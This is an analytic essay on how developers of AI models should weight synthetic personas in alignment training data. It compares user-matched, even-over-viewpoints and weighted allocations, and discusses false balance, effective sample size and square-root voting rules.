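The main moral argument for matching the developer's users is that they bear the direct effects of the model. If it gives bad advice about leaving a marriage, the person who asked lives with the result. Many political philosophers hold that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. On this view, a Claude user has a better claim to influence Claude than someone who has never heard of it.

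Matching personas to users also has a practical justification, which doesn't depend on who deserves a say. Training data works best when it resembles the situations in which the model will be used, and user-matched personas ask about the exams, laws and family arrangements that the developer's users deal with, in those users' languages. This is a strong reason to use them as simulated users, as NVIDIA mostly does with its census personas, but a weaker reason to let them judge the answers, since knowing what people will ask doesn't settle whose idea of a good answer the model should learn.

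The moral argument proves less than it seems to, because a model's advice also affects people who never use it. When a user asks whether to put a parent in a care home, the parent has more at stake than the user. Advice to a landlord on how to evict a tenant affects the tenant, who isn't in the conversation. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the philosopher Robert Goodin argued that the principle of giving a say to everyone affected by a decision, applied consistently, would give nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything. A chatbot with a billion users comes close to affecting that many people.

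One reply is to give people influence in proportion to their stakes, as Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey proposed in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010). Users as a group would probably still get more influence than non-users. But a developer has no measure of stakes. Message counts, token counts and revenue are poor substitutes, since one question about a dying father's treatment can matter more than a year of formatting requests.

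### People missing from the user data

Wealthier people are more likely to have access to an AI assistant, so matching personas to its users gives them more influence over its values. A Nigerian who can't afford a good internet connection can't use the assistant and has no part in shaping it either. Other people lack access regardless of income. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, so personas that exactly matched its users would leave out nearly everyone in a country of 1.4 billion.

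Business customers create another gap in the data about users. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers only accounts that individuals generally manage, and excludes enterprise use and Codex, the company's coding agent. Those exclusions are reasonable for a study of consumers, but many people use a model through another company's product. For example, a hospital that builds an advice service on a developer's model is a single customer but may serve 200,000 patients. The developer sees the hospital's traffic but may have no record of the patients' ages, countries or beliefs. Counting by account would treat all the patients together as one user, while counting by revenue would weight them by how much the hospital pays.

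The developer can ask business customers whom they serve, and large ones will often know. Their answers would at least give the developer a rough estimate where it now has none.

### Expected and intended users

Several of these objections apply to a developer's *present* users, so the developer could instead match the users it expects to have. User bases change quickly. In France and Czechia, the share of ChatGPT messages sent by people aged 35 and over rose by more than 10 percentage points in one year. By May 2025, adoption was growing over four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*.

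A target changes more slowly than such growth rates suggest. Suppose poor countries have 10% of a product's users and grow by 40% a year, while rich countries grow by 10%. The poor countries' share would reach 15% after two years and 27% after five. A forecast also continues the feedback loop, because people whom the current model puts off won't appear in the trend.

Targeting *intended* users avoids this. If a developer decides that its model is for all adults in India, the target stays the same when some of them stop using it, and their leaving is a sign that the model serves them badly. The developer can then look for suitable personas, much as Li and colleagues retrieve personas that fit a described audience. Intended users can include a hospital's patients as well as the developer's own subscribers.

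A developer can define its intended users in whatever way suits it, which is a problem for this approach. A company that wants wealthy professionals as customers can call them its intended users, and no usage data could prove it wrong. If a company says its model is for everyone, it has in effect chosen the world's population, which survey data covers incompletely. Publishing the intended share of each group before generating any personas would at least let outsiders compare those shares with the model's actual users.

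## Spreading personas evenly over viewpoints

A developer who wants to spread personas evenly over viewpoints needs a list of viewpoints, and most of the difficulty with this target comes from that list. The developer doesn't need a census or user records, because it doesn't matter how many people hold each view.

Spreading personas evenly over viewpoints is attractive because a persona set can match a population closely and still omit a view altogether. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give an example in which 70% of a group choose one answer, 20% another and 10% a third. A model that gives those answers 70%, 30% and 0% of the time has misplaced only 10 percentage points, but it never gives the answer that one person in ten would choose. This is a small error by the standard of density matching but a failure by the standard of support coverage,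 because one region of the space of views is empty.

Support coverage requires at least one persona in every region, while an even spread requires the same number in each. Some developers move partway toward an even spread without stating it as a goal. Doan and colleagues limited how many personas each demographic combination could have and filtered out near-duplicate descriptions, which together removed 17,092 profiles. Such a limit reduces the number of personas from common groups but adds none from rare ones, and it doesn't address viewpoints. Deduplication also made Persona Hub more even, but across descriptions rather than opinions.

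### How Persona Generators works

Paglieri and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried more deliberately to achieve breadth. They built programs that write a new set of personas for each situation a user describes, and an automatic search that improves those programs.

The process starts with a short description, such as elderly people in a Japanese village in 2010. Gemini 2.5 Pro expands it, chooses two or three axes on which the people might differ, and writes a questionnaire. For the village, it chose community cohesion, adoption of technology and adherence to tradition. Each item is a statement that a persona rates from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The team made 50 questionnaires this way, used 40 during the search and kept 10 for a final test. The subjects include plant-based diets in India, the morale of the Greek army at Troy, and moral dilemmas in 2045.

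A program then writes 25 personas in two stages. First, a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, writes brief sketches one at a time, so that each can differ from the earlier ones, and chooses each persona's position on every axis. One of the three programs that the search started from instead takes these positions from a quasi-random sequence, a list of numbers that fills a space more evenly than random draws do, and the model only puts them into words. The model then expands all the sketches into full descriptions in parallel.

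Next, Gemma answers the questionnaire as each persona. For each answer, it identifies the kind of situation, the kind of person the persona is, and what such a person would do. The software clears the persona's memory between questions so that earlier answers don't affect later ones. It then averages each persona's answers for each axis, which gives the persona a point in a two- or three-dimensional space. The team can then measure how well the 25 points fill that space.

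Finally, a search system called AlphaEvolve has Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite the program, tests the new version, and keeps the versions that score best on at least one measure. Some rewriting instructions were specific, such as requesting personas at the extremes of each axis, while others called for "a crazy idea". The search took 500 rounds, about three days and some 25 million calls to Gemma. It produced an ordinary program that can write further sets with little compute.

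### Six measures of spread

Paglieri and colleagues used six measures because a search that maximizes only one can find sets of personas that score well on it without being well spread.

| Measure | Definition | Better if | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of the space that lies near at least one persona | Higher | Ignores crowding |
| Convex hull volume | Volume of the smallest convex shape containing every persona | Higher | A few extremists can enclose an empty middle |
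| Mean pairwise distance | Average distance between two personas | Higher | Rewards opposed camps |
| Minimum pairwise distance | Distance between the two closest personas | Higher | One pair of near-twins ruins it |
| Dispersion | Radius of the largest empty region | Lower | Depends on a single gap |
| KL divergence from an even reference | Mismatch with a quasi-random set | Lower | Noisy with few personas |

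To estimate coverage, the software scatters 10,000 random points over the space and counts those within a set distance of a persona. The distance is chosen so that an ideal quasi-random set of the same size would reach 99% of the points. In a simplified example with one axis from 1 to 5 and a distance of 0.4, five evenly spaced personas cover the whole axis, but five bunched between 2.8 and 3.2 cover only 30% of it, from 2.4 to 3.6.

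Mean distance isn't enough on its own, because a search that maximized it would put personas at the two extremes and none in between. On the same axis, a large set with half its personas at 1 and half at 5 has a mean distance of about 2, while an evenly spread set has about 1.3.

### Breadth and human data

Paglieri and colleagues compared the best evolved program with four alternatives: NVIDIA's US personas; Diversity Prompting, in which Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote the starting program to produce more variety; the Concordia generator, which writes each persona a series of formative memories; and giving the model only a name.

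The two middle columns below come from the ten held-back questionnaires, with 25 personas each. The last two come from a separate test on the Big Five Inventory, a standard personality questionnaire. That test compared 100 personas from each method with 1,000 people who had taken the questionnaire online.

| Source of personas | Coverage of the axes | Hull volume | Coverage of the human range | KL divergence from humans |
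|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved program | 82% | 0.36 | 62.9% | 0.99 |
| Nemotron-Personas | 73% | 0.24 | 51.5% | 3.00 |
| Diversity Prompting | 65% | 0.18 | 54.1% | 2.16 |
| Concordia generator | 49% | 0.05 | 44.0% | 3.73 |
| Name only | 44% | 0.02 | 28.1% | 5.03 |

The evolved program was the broadest, as expected from a search for breadth. Surprisingly, it also matched the density of human answers more closely than personas built from US statistics did, as measured by KL divergence (last column).

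The explanation is that language models bunch their personas so tightly that a set spread too widely can be the smaller error. Suppose people's scores on some trait fall into five levels:

| Level | People | Bunched set | Even set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 20% |
| 2 | 20% | 9% | 20% |
| 3 | 40% | 80% | 20% |
| 4 | 20% | 9% | 20% |
| 5 | 10% | 1% | 20% |
| KL divergence from people | | 0.50 | 0.14 |

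The last row comes from

KL divergence = sum over levels of (share of people × log(share of people ÷ share of personas))

This grows quickly where people are common and personas are rare, and Wu and Bodhwani point out that it becomes infinite if the personas miss a level entirely. The bunched set does badly because it nearly misses levels 1 and 5, which hold a fifth of the people.

The even set scores better only because the bunched set is a poor copy of the human shares. A set that reproduced those shares would score zero. The even set also loses its advantage when people mostly agree. If 90% of people were at level 3, with 3% each at levels 2 and 4 and 2% each at levels 1 and 5, the bunched set would score 0.07 and the even set 1.15. Personality questionnaires measure traits on which people differ widely, but on many moral questions people mostly agree. Hardly anyone thinks it is fine to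 torture a cat for fun, for example. Paglieri and colleagues didn't test any moral questions, so their result can't show that breadth would improve the match on moral views.

The human comparison also has smaller weaknesses. The 1,000 respondents are internet users who chose to take a personality test. The team says the search never used the Big Five Inventory, but Gemini received it as one of four example questionnaires for writing the others. Even the best set left more than a third of the human range uncovered.

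The comparison also disadvantages NVIDIA's personas more than it appears to. They describe present-day Americans, but five of the ten test questionnaires are set in the past or in legend, including one on Viking warriors and one on Camelot. The evolved program is also given the axes in advance and can write the scores into its descriptions. For instance, an electrician named Elias says his "AGI Threat Appraisal is sky-high at 0.91", so his answers partly show whether Gemma acts on a number in his description.

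One of the figures for NVIDIA's set looks wrong. When the team went from 25 personas to 100 on the same test questionnaires, the set's mean distance fell from 2.56 to 0.90 and its hull volume from 0.24 to 0.08. With randomly drawn personas, the mean distance should stay about the same as more are drawn, and the hull volume should grow. The other baselines don't show a similar drop. The Big Five test also used 100 personas, and the paper has no error bars because repeated runs would have cost too much, so somebody should repeat the comparison with NVIDIA's set before relying on the size of the gap. Diversity Prompting is a fairer comparison because it started from the same program as the evolved one. The evolved program clearly beat it on the human data and on most measures of spread, but not on evenness at 100 personas.

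A wide spread of personas is not very useful if the personas are unrealistic. The team had three models judge 1,000 personas, and the models rated between 93.0% and 99.2% of them realistic. One of the exceptions was a medical student with the financial skills of a hedge-fund manager. But the range of people a model rates as realistic may be as narrow as the range of personas it writes, and nobody asked people who hold those views whether they recognized themselves in the personas. *Persona Policies* describes a similar search for simulated customers that includes human-likeness in the score, which at least stops the search from sacrificing realism for spread.

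The variety did carry over to free text. After a simulated car crash, the baseline personas were polite and cooperative even toward a distracted driver who had badly damaged their car. Some pairs from the evolved program were just as kind, including one in which a driver offered the other a biscuit. Another pair traded insults until one of them demanded the police. This matters more to a developer than another point of coverage, because training data consists of free text rather than questionnaire scores.

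### Splitting one view into five

In the example with four outlooks, an even spread gives A, B, C and D 25% of the personas each. Suppose B's holders belong to five religious denominations with somewhat different teachings, and somebody lists these separately. There are then eight viewpoints with 12.5% each, so B's total share rises from 25% to 62.5% even though nobody's views have changed.

| Entries for B | Viewpoints on the list | B's total share | Share for each of A, C and D |
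|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 5 | 40% | 20% |
| 5 | 8 | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 13 | 76.9% | 7.7% |

The split may be justified, because the denominations might really disagree about divorce or contraception. But A may have its own schools of thought that the developer knows less about. If so, spreading personas evenly gives B extra personas because the developer is more familiar with it.

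Spreading personas evenly over reasons can also give a different result from spreading them evenly over conclusions. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) measures how fully models discuss the values at stake in clinical decisions, using separate scores that weight every value equally, weight both choices equally, or weight the choices by physicians' preferences. If five values favor a treatment and two oppose it, weighting the values equally gives the treatment's side 71%, while weighting the choices equally gives it 50%.

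Philosophers know this problem from the *principle of indifference*, the rule that possibilities should get equal probability when there is no reason to favor any of them. John Maynard Keynes named it in 1921 and showed that it leads to contradictions. In *Problems for Probability*, the philosopher John Norton retells Keynes's example of a book whose cover you haven't seen. The cover is either red or not red, so the probability that it is red is a half. By the same reasoning, the probabilities of black and blue are also a half each, so the three add up to more than one.

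Developers cannot always spread personas over the finest possible list of viewpoints, because a continuous scale has no finest division. Such a scale also often has no single natural form. Suppose personas differ in how many strangers an act must save to justify killing one person, from 1 to 100. If a developer spaces them evenly on that number, about 9% accept killing one person to save fewer than ten. The developer could also describe the same attitudes by the weight each persona gives a stranger's life relative to the victim's, which runs from 1 down to 1/100. If the personas are spaced evenly on that weight, about 91% accept killing one to save fewer than ten.

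Norton's solution is that someone with no evidence should treat the possibilities alike without giving them probabilities. A developer can't do that, because a dataset has a definite number of examples for each view. But they can defend a particular way of dividing up the views by saying what it is for. If a model will discuss assisted dying, for example, the developer needs a list of positions on it, and denominations that agree can share an entry.

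People who design voting systems face a version of this problem and call near-identical options *clones*. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) gives the example of a group choosing a restaurant, where someone wants the two floors of a Chinese restaurant listed separately on the ballot. A good voting rule gives the same result whether the restaurant is listed once or by floor. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes a similar weakness in a standard method of training on preferences, where near-copies of an answer can change how strongly the model favors it.

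Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, offer a remedy in which similar items share their weight. They designed it for news feeds that somebody floods with variations of one message, but it would work for viewpoints. In its simplest form:

1. Choose a similarity threshold, and link all items that are closer together than that.
2. Group the items that have exactly the same links.
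3. Give every group an equal share, and divide it equally among the group's members.
4. Repeat for every threshold up to some maximum, and average the results.

Suppose the maximum is 1, B's five denominations are 0.1 apart, and A, C and D are more than 1 away from everything else. For the lowest tenth of the thresholds, all eight items are separate and B has 62.5%. For the other nine tenths, the denominations form one group and B has 25%. The average is

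0.1 × 62.5% + 0.9 × 25% = 28.75%

So B gains a little from its internal differences without dominating the set. If the denominations were 0.5 apart, B would have 43.75%. The result depends on the distance, which Berriaud and colleagues don't specify. They want the people responsible to choose it openly and by agreement. Their method replaces an argument about how many viewpoints there are with one about how far apart they are, which is an improvement because a developer can estimate distance from people's answers to the same survey questions.

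### When a model chooses the axes

In Persona Generators, Gemini 2.5 Pro picks the axes, so nobody has to list them by hand. For a questionnaire about the job losses that human-level AI might cause in 2035, it chose how threatening people find the technology and how much opportunity they see in it. Those axes are sensible, but they don't capture whether a persona thinks that work is a religious duty or that the public should own the machines. The search rewards a program only for spreading personas along the chosen axes, so the personas could all have the same view of everything else.

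The choice of dimensions matters even more for moral questions. If a model divided opinion on assisted dying by respect for individual choice and belief in the sanctity of life, a developer could create personas with every combination of those views without including anyone who thinks the decision belongs to the family.

Adding more axes soon becomes impractical. With three levels on each axis (low, middle and high), two axes have nine combinations, three have 27, and ten have 59,049. A set of 25 personas can't cover all the combinations of three axes. Somebody has to leave most differences out, and when a model makes that choice, the developer may never learn which differences it considered.

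Models also tend to find too many viewpoints. On *PERSPECTRA*, a benchmark of 3,810 arguments on 100 controversial topics, leading models often overestimated the number of distinct opinions in a discussion. Models probably make this mistake more often with familiar positions, and if so, spreading personas evenly over a model's list of viewpoints will overrepresent those positions.

The search for better programs has a similar bias. Paglieri and colleagues acknowledge that the tendencies of the model rewriting the code affect what the search finds. One of their instructions was to add opinions about the axes to each description so that a questionnaire could measure them. This raises the score, but it also produces personas who seem to think about little besides those axes.

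Even with a good list, the generating model may not write every persona equally well. *POW* (2025) reports that most of the models it tested would not or could not argue for authoritarian positions, or for economically right-wing and socially liberal ones, though they readily argued for extreme left-liberal views. Newer versions of Meta's Llama argued for a wider range than older ones. A plan with 250 personas for each outlook could still produce much less convincing advocates for some outlooks than for others.

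The alternative is to define the viewpoints by people's answers. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,208 Americans who matched the population by age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each participant wrote short statements of opinion on three questions and voted on other people's statements. An algorithm then grouped participants who voted alike, choosing the number of groups that gave the clearest separation. A question about gun control produced six viewpoints. The viewpoints still depend on the algorithm and on who took part, and they would miss any view that nobody in the sample holds. But people's votes are a better basis for them than a model's guess.

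*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) compares models' texts with individual human responses, without using categories, to find what the models never produce. This could reveal a gap that the chosen axes don't show, but a developer couldn't use it to decide how many personas of each kind to make.

### The case for an equal hearing

On the gun-control question, counting people gives very different results from counting viewpoints. About 61% of participants wanted stricter laws, and about 5% wanted some regulation while keeping gun rights. An answer that reflected only those two views would represent two thirds of the people but only a third of the viewpoints. In a set of 1,000 personas, the larger group would get 610 places if they were allocated by group size, but 167 if they were spread evenly over viewpoints. The smaller group would go from 50 to 167.

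The even spread protects minorities, which is one reason to prefer it. The 20 personas that outlook D gets under the world target may all make the same point, while the 250 it gets under the even spread can show how D's holders disagree with each other and answer objections. This protection addresses a gap in the answers models give. Poole-Dayan and colleagues had participants rate how well answers from eight models, all from 2025 or earlier, represented them. On average, the answers adequately covered fewer than 40% of the viewpoints, and even the best-rated answers of all eight together would have missed nearly a third. The omissions weren't limited to small groups, since most of the models also often failed to satisfy the largest one.

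The other reason is that the majority may be wrong. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that anyone who silences an opinion assumes their own infallibility. The opinion might be true, or partly true. Even if it is false, people who never hear the truth challenged will hold it as a prejudice and forget the reasons for it. In 1867, Mill asked the House of Commons to give women the vote on the same terms as men, and lost by 196 to 73. A model trained on personas in proportion to British opinion at the time would have learned mostly arguments against women's suffrage.

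Still, Mill argues against silencing opinions, and a view can be heard without getting an equal share of the personas. It needs enough personas to state its case well, and that number doesn't depend on how many other views there are. Mill did think that the minority opinion on the great open questions of politics deserves extra encouragement, but he meant opinions neglected at a particular time and place, not every opinion that anyone holds.

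He also insisted that people should hear an opinion from someone who actually believes it, and a generated persona may not meet that standard. One example persona in Paglieri and colleagues' paper is Alfie Bell, a civil servant with great faith in institutions. In his description, he explains away inaction and filters out dissenting opinions, which is how an opponent of his view would portray him. Personas like Alfie would give his view its share of the set without representing it fairly. The developer could ask people who hold the view to check the personas, or base the personas on what those people have written.

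### False balance and fringe views

The main objection comes from journalism, where *false balance* means presenting two sides as equally supported when the evidence favors one. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined articles on global warming in four leading US newspapers. About half gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that natural changes alone explain it, long after climate scientists had largely settled the question.

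An even spread can do the same to training data. One of Gemini's questionnaires measures Americans' belief in conspiracy theories on three axes. The science and medicine axis includes the claims that vaccines cause autism and that climate change is a hoax. If personas are spread evenly along that axis, about half of them lean toward believing such claims. That is useful for testing how a chatbot handles conspiracy theorists, but bad for teaching it medicine. A model that learns from frequencies could also mistake a repeated view for a common one, as Berriaud and colleagues note that people tend to do.

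The best reply is that false balance concerns facts, and many moral disputes don't depend on facts. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, the political scientist Andrew Hall sees the death penalty as a topic where people might agree about the facts but disagree about which values matter most. No evidence could show that presenting both sides of such a dispute equally is misleading.

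In practice, values and facts are often mixed. Somebody may support the death penalty only because they believe it deters murder. A developer can separate the two by spreading the personas evenly over values and holding all of them to the same evidence. A persona who opposes vaccine mandates would then argue from bodily freedom and never claim that vaccines cause autism. Such personas are less typical of real opponents, but they present the position in its strongest form, which is what Mill wanted people to hear. The result may not look balanced. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) mentions studies in which models that focused on accuracy appeared politically biased because the facts favored one side. A developer who corrected for that appearance would reintroduce false balance.

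AI companies' published policies cover how models treat viewpoints, not how many personas or examples each viewpoint gets. Anthropic's *election safeguards update* says the company trains Claude to give different political viewpoints equal depth and rigor. OpenAI's rules for its models, as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook*, call for "fairly representing significant viewpoints from reliable sources". The words "significant" and "reliable" exclude some views from this fair representation.

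An even spread needs a similar rule for which views to include, because otherwise the list would be endless. If a list has ten views, one held by one person in 1,000 gets a tenth of the personas, which is 100 times its share of the population. Some people defend slavery, and few developers would want a tenth of their personas to do so. Poole-Dayan and colleagues include only "reasonable" answers. Under their definition, which comes from earlier work, an answer is reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it.

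Both parts of the definition cause problems. Someone has to judge the evidence for a moral view, and that person has moral views too. Counting supporters brings back the population figures that the even spread was supposed to ignore, and a small difference in support can decide whether a view gets a full share of the personas or none. Suppose the developer admits any view that at least 1.5% of people hold. Outlook D, held by 2% of the world's population, would qualify and get 25% of the personas. But only 1% of the product's users hold it, so D would get none if the developer counted users instead. A rule based on numbers would also admit a cruel view if enough people held it.

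Without an entry rule, a longer list can assign many personas to views that people don't actually hold. Wu and Bodhwani recommend pairing coverage with *validity*, the share of listed views that people actually hold or find defensible. A model that lists 20 views, including all six that people hold, has full coverage but only 30% validity. If personas were spread evenly over that list, 70% of them would represent the other 14 views.

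How much harm an even spread does depends on what the personas are for. If they write arguments, D's 250 personas teach the model what D's holders think and why, and the model can learn separately that few people agree with them. If the personas choose between answers, each one counts as a vote. Suppose holders of A and B would permit some practice and holders of C and D would forbid it. In the example's world population, 70% would permit it. Under the even spread the vote is tied, and after B splits into five denominations, 75% are in favor. A developer who wants verdicts from an evenly spread set should therefore weight the personas.

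## Covering every view first and weighting afterwards

An even spread gives outlook D extra votes, and weighting can remove them without discarding any personas. The developer writes 250 personas for each outlook, then decides separately how much each persona counts. The even spread left the vote tied. Weighting the same personas to match the world population restores the 70% majority for permission, and D still has 250 personas to explain the objection.

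The *importance weight* of a kind of persona is

w = p / q

where p is its share of the target and q is its share of the set. D has 2% of the world and 25% of the even set, so each D persona gets a weight of 0.02/0.25, or 0.08. Each B persona gets 0.45/0.25, or 1.8. During training, the developer can multiply each example's effect by its persona's weight, or draw examples with probabilities proportional to the weights.

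One set of personas can therefore serve several targets. If the product gains a different kind of user, the developer recalculates four numbers and keeps the same set.

### What weighting costs

Unequal weights make results less precise, because a few heavily weighted personas can dominate an average. The *effective sample size* measures this loss as the number of equally weighted personas that would give the same precision. Suppose answers vary equally in every group, with variance σ². The average of n equally weighted answers then has a variance of σ²/n, while a weighted average has a variance of σ² × (sum of w²) / (sum of w)². The two match when n equals

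effective sample size = (sum of w)² / (sum of w²)

With equal weights, this is the number of personas. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) notes that it falls toward 1 as a single weight comes to dominate.

The direction of the weighting matters a great deal. Here are 1,000 personas spread evenly and weighted to the world, and 1,000 in world proportions weighted to evenness:

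| | Even set: personas | Weight to match the world | World set: personas | Weight to match an even spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 250 | 1 | 250 | 1 |
| B | 250 | 1.8 | 450 | 0.56 |
| C | 250 | 1.12 | 280 | 0.89 |
| D | 250 | 0.08 | 20 | 12.5 |
| Sum of w | | 1,000 | | 1,000 |
| Sum of w² | | 1,375 | | 3,737 |
| Effective sample size | | 727 | | 268 |

In the world set, 20 personas must count as 250, so each needs a weight of 12.5. Those 20 account for 3,125 of the 3,737 in the sum of squared weights. The margin of error for a percentage is about 3.1 points with 1,000 equally weighted personas, 3.6 points with an effective size of 727, and 6.0 points with 268. Weighting the even set to the national census instead would leave an effective size of about 600, and weighting it to the user base would leave about 572.

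The 727 figure applies to questions about the whole population. For a question about D's holders alone, all 250 D personas have the same weight, so weighting loses no precision. The margin of error on how D's holders divide is about 6 points, compared with 22 points for the 20 D personas in the world set.

The formula can't show this difference because it uses only the weights and ignores both the question and the samples (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018, *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*). The world set needs no weights to match the world, so it scores a perfect 1,000 however poorly it covers D. The formula can also underestimate efficiency. In one of the paper's tests, taking a fixed number of samples from each of three components, instead of leaving those numbers to chance, made an estimate about seven times as efficient as the formula indicated. Quotas for each outlook help in the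 same way when the outlooks give different answers.

Reductions in effective size also multiply across attributes. If correcting each of ten unrelated attributes reduces the effective size by 10%, correcting all ten reduces it by 65%. A developer who wants to match age, region, religion, education and several moral questions at once can end up relying on a handful of personas. Survey statisticians often limit this loss by capping the largest weights. In the world set, a cap of 5 would raise the effective size from 268 to 650, but D would then have 12% of the total weight instead of 25%.

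A developer who doesn't want to carry weights through the training pipeline can convert the weighted set into an unweighted one. *Inference with finite time series II* (2025), a paper on statistical methods, compares two ways to do this. One keeps each item with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight. This would leave about 556 personas if the even set were matched to the world, but only 80, with 20 from each outlook, if the world set were matched to an even spread.

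The other way draws 1,000 personas with repeats allowed, and each D persona in the world set would then appear about 12 or 13 times. All the copies have equal weight, so the formula reports an effective size of 1,000 again. Elvira and colleagues call attention to this paradox, which would persist even if the whole set consisted of one persona copied 1,000 times. Counting the copies gives a more honest figure:

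effective sample size = (total number of copies)² / (sum of the squared number of copies of each persona)

For the world set, this comes to about 211. The resulting training data would include D's case often, but always from the same 20 invented people.

### Views that no weight can restore

If no persona in a set holds some view, then q is zero and the weight p/q is undefined. Raising the other personas' weights only adds emphasis to views already in the set. The effective sample size can be at its maximum even when a view is missing, so it can't be used to detect the gap.

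The chance that a random sample of n personas misses a view held by a share p of the population is

chance of missing the view = (1 − p)ⁿ

A sample of 1,000 personas has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of missing a view that one person in 1,000 holds. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 personas. If there are ten unrelated views this rare, a sample of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of including all of them.

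One persona is also too few to show how a view's holders reason or where they disagree. If one person in 1,000 holds the view, a developer needs 30,000 randomly drawn personas to expect 30 who hold it, and the actual number could still range from about 19 to 41 by chance. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* gives a more extreme example, where ten million random draws from a bell curve produce about three at least five standard deviations above the average. Drawing from a distribution aimed at that region makes every sample useful.

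Developers can do the same with personas, and more easily. To find 30 people who hold a view shared by one person in 1,000, a pollster may have to contact tens of thousands, while a developer can ask a model to write 30 personas who hold it. But the developer has to know that the view exists, and the model has to be able to write it convincingly. Weighting doesn't fix unconvincing personas. If D's personas are caricatures, a weight of 0.08 only reduces their influence.

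Even very large persona sets have gaps when the categories are fine enough. Song and Hong examined a million Korean personas and found no gaps with ten-year age groups. With five-year groups, one of the 544 combinations of sex, province and age was empty, and with single years of age, 25 of 2,754 were empty. They also found combinations with only one record, which a developer could weight but shouldn't rely on.

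Paglieri and colleagues remark that a set covering every possible view can be resampled to match any target, but even their best set does not cover every view.

### Between proportional and even

A developer may not want to choose between 20 D personas and 250. A *minimum share* guarantees each view some fraction of the set and scales the other views down to make room. A *mixture of targets* fills part of the set from one target and the rest from another. *Power-law allocation* makes each view's share proportional to its population share raised to a power:

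share of a view = pᵃ / (sum of pᵃ over all views)

When a is 1, the shares match the population, and when a is 0, they are equal. When a is 0.5, each view is weighted by the square root of its population share. The square roots of 0.25, 0.45, 0.28 and 0.02 are 0.50, 0.67, 0.53 and 0.14, and dividing each by their total of 1.84 gives about 27%, 36%, 29% and 8%.

The last two columns give the effective size of a set of 1,000 after weighting it to either extreme.

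| Allocation | A | B | C | D | Weighted to the world | Weighted to an even spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World shares (a = 1) | 25% | 45% | 28% | 2% | 1,000 | 268 |
| Minimum share of 10% | 23% | 41% | 26% | 10% | 934 | 774 |
| Square root (a = 0.5) | 27% | 36% | 29% | 8% | 940 | 698 |
| Half world, half even | 25% | 35% | 26.5% | 13.5% | 887 | 887 |
| Even spread (a = 0) | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 727 | 1,000 |

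All the compromises reduce the effective sample size much less than the even spread does when the developer weights the personas back to world population shares. The 10% minimum gives D five times as many personas as its population share would and reduces the effective size by only 7%. A 3% minimum, enough for 30 personas, would reduce it by less than 0.5%.

Unlike the others, the half-and-half mixture guarantees that no weight toward either target exceeds 2, because every view has at least half the share that either target gives it. The effective size therefore can't fall below 500, and it is the same whichever target the set is weighted toward. A mixture therefore suits a developer who hasn't decided which target to use. Mixtures can also combine other targets, such as the world's population and the product's users.

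Power-law allocation works well when groups differ greatly in size. With a square root, India would get about 33 times as many personas as Estonia instead of 1,100 times. But the exponent has no obvious meaning for a single view, and it can have odd effects. View A gets 25% of the personas under both the world shares and the even spread, but 27% under the square root. A view with a zero share in the population figures also stays at zero under any positive exponent, whereas a minimum share or a mixture with an even spread can still include it.

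A minimum share is easier to explain, because the developer can say that 30 personas are enough to state a view's case. It works badly when there are many tiny views. If 20 views are each held by 0.1% of the population, their holders make up 2% of people, but a 3% minimum would give them 60% of the personas, and the effective size after weighting to match the world population would be about 416.

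All of the compromises give a view a larger share when it is split into several. If B's five denominations are listed separately, each with 9% of the world's people, B's total rises from 41% to 50% under the 10% minimum, from 35% to 54% under the mixture, and from 36% to 56% under the square root. Only the proportional allocation is unaffected. Weighting the finished set to match the world's population corrects B's share of the votes, but B still gets more room than the others to argue its case.

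### Oversampling without extra votes

Survey researchers have long decided separately whom to interview and how much each answer counts. To get enough interviews to learn what a small minority thinks, they *oversample* it, meaning they interview more of its members than its share of the population calls for. When they report national figures, they weight those answers down so that the minority counts only in proportion to its size.

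Oversampling a group can also make the national total more precise. Jerzy Neyman showed in 1934 that, if every interview costs the same, the total is most precise when each group's number of interviews is proportional to its size multiplied by how much its members' answers vary. Suppose D's holders are evenly split on a yes-or-no question, while 10% of everyone else says yes. D should then get 3.3% of the interviews instead of 2%. That is far below the 25% it would get under an even spread, so the case for an even spread has to rest on hearing D's reasons rather than on measuring overall opinion more accurately.

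### The square root and the European Union

Penrose's square-root rule looks like power-law allocation with a = 0.5, but it comes from an argument about voting. Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist, proposed it in 1946 for international assemblies in which each country casts a single block of votes. According to *Square root voting in the Council of the European Union* (2007), the rule is meant to give every citizen the same influence on the outcome, whatever the size of their country.

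Penrose measured a citizen's influence by the chance that their vote decides the national result when everyone else votes at random. Their vote is decisive only if the other N voters split exactly in half, which has a probability of about √(2/(πN)). This probability is 8% with 100 other voters and 0.8% with 10,000, so a citizen has a tenth of the influence when there are a hundred times as many voters. If a country's influence in the assembly grows with the square root of its population, citizens of large and small countries have equal influence there. Germany, with 160 times as many people as Malta, would then have about 12.6 times Malta's influence.

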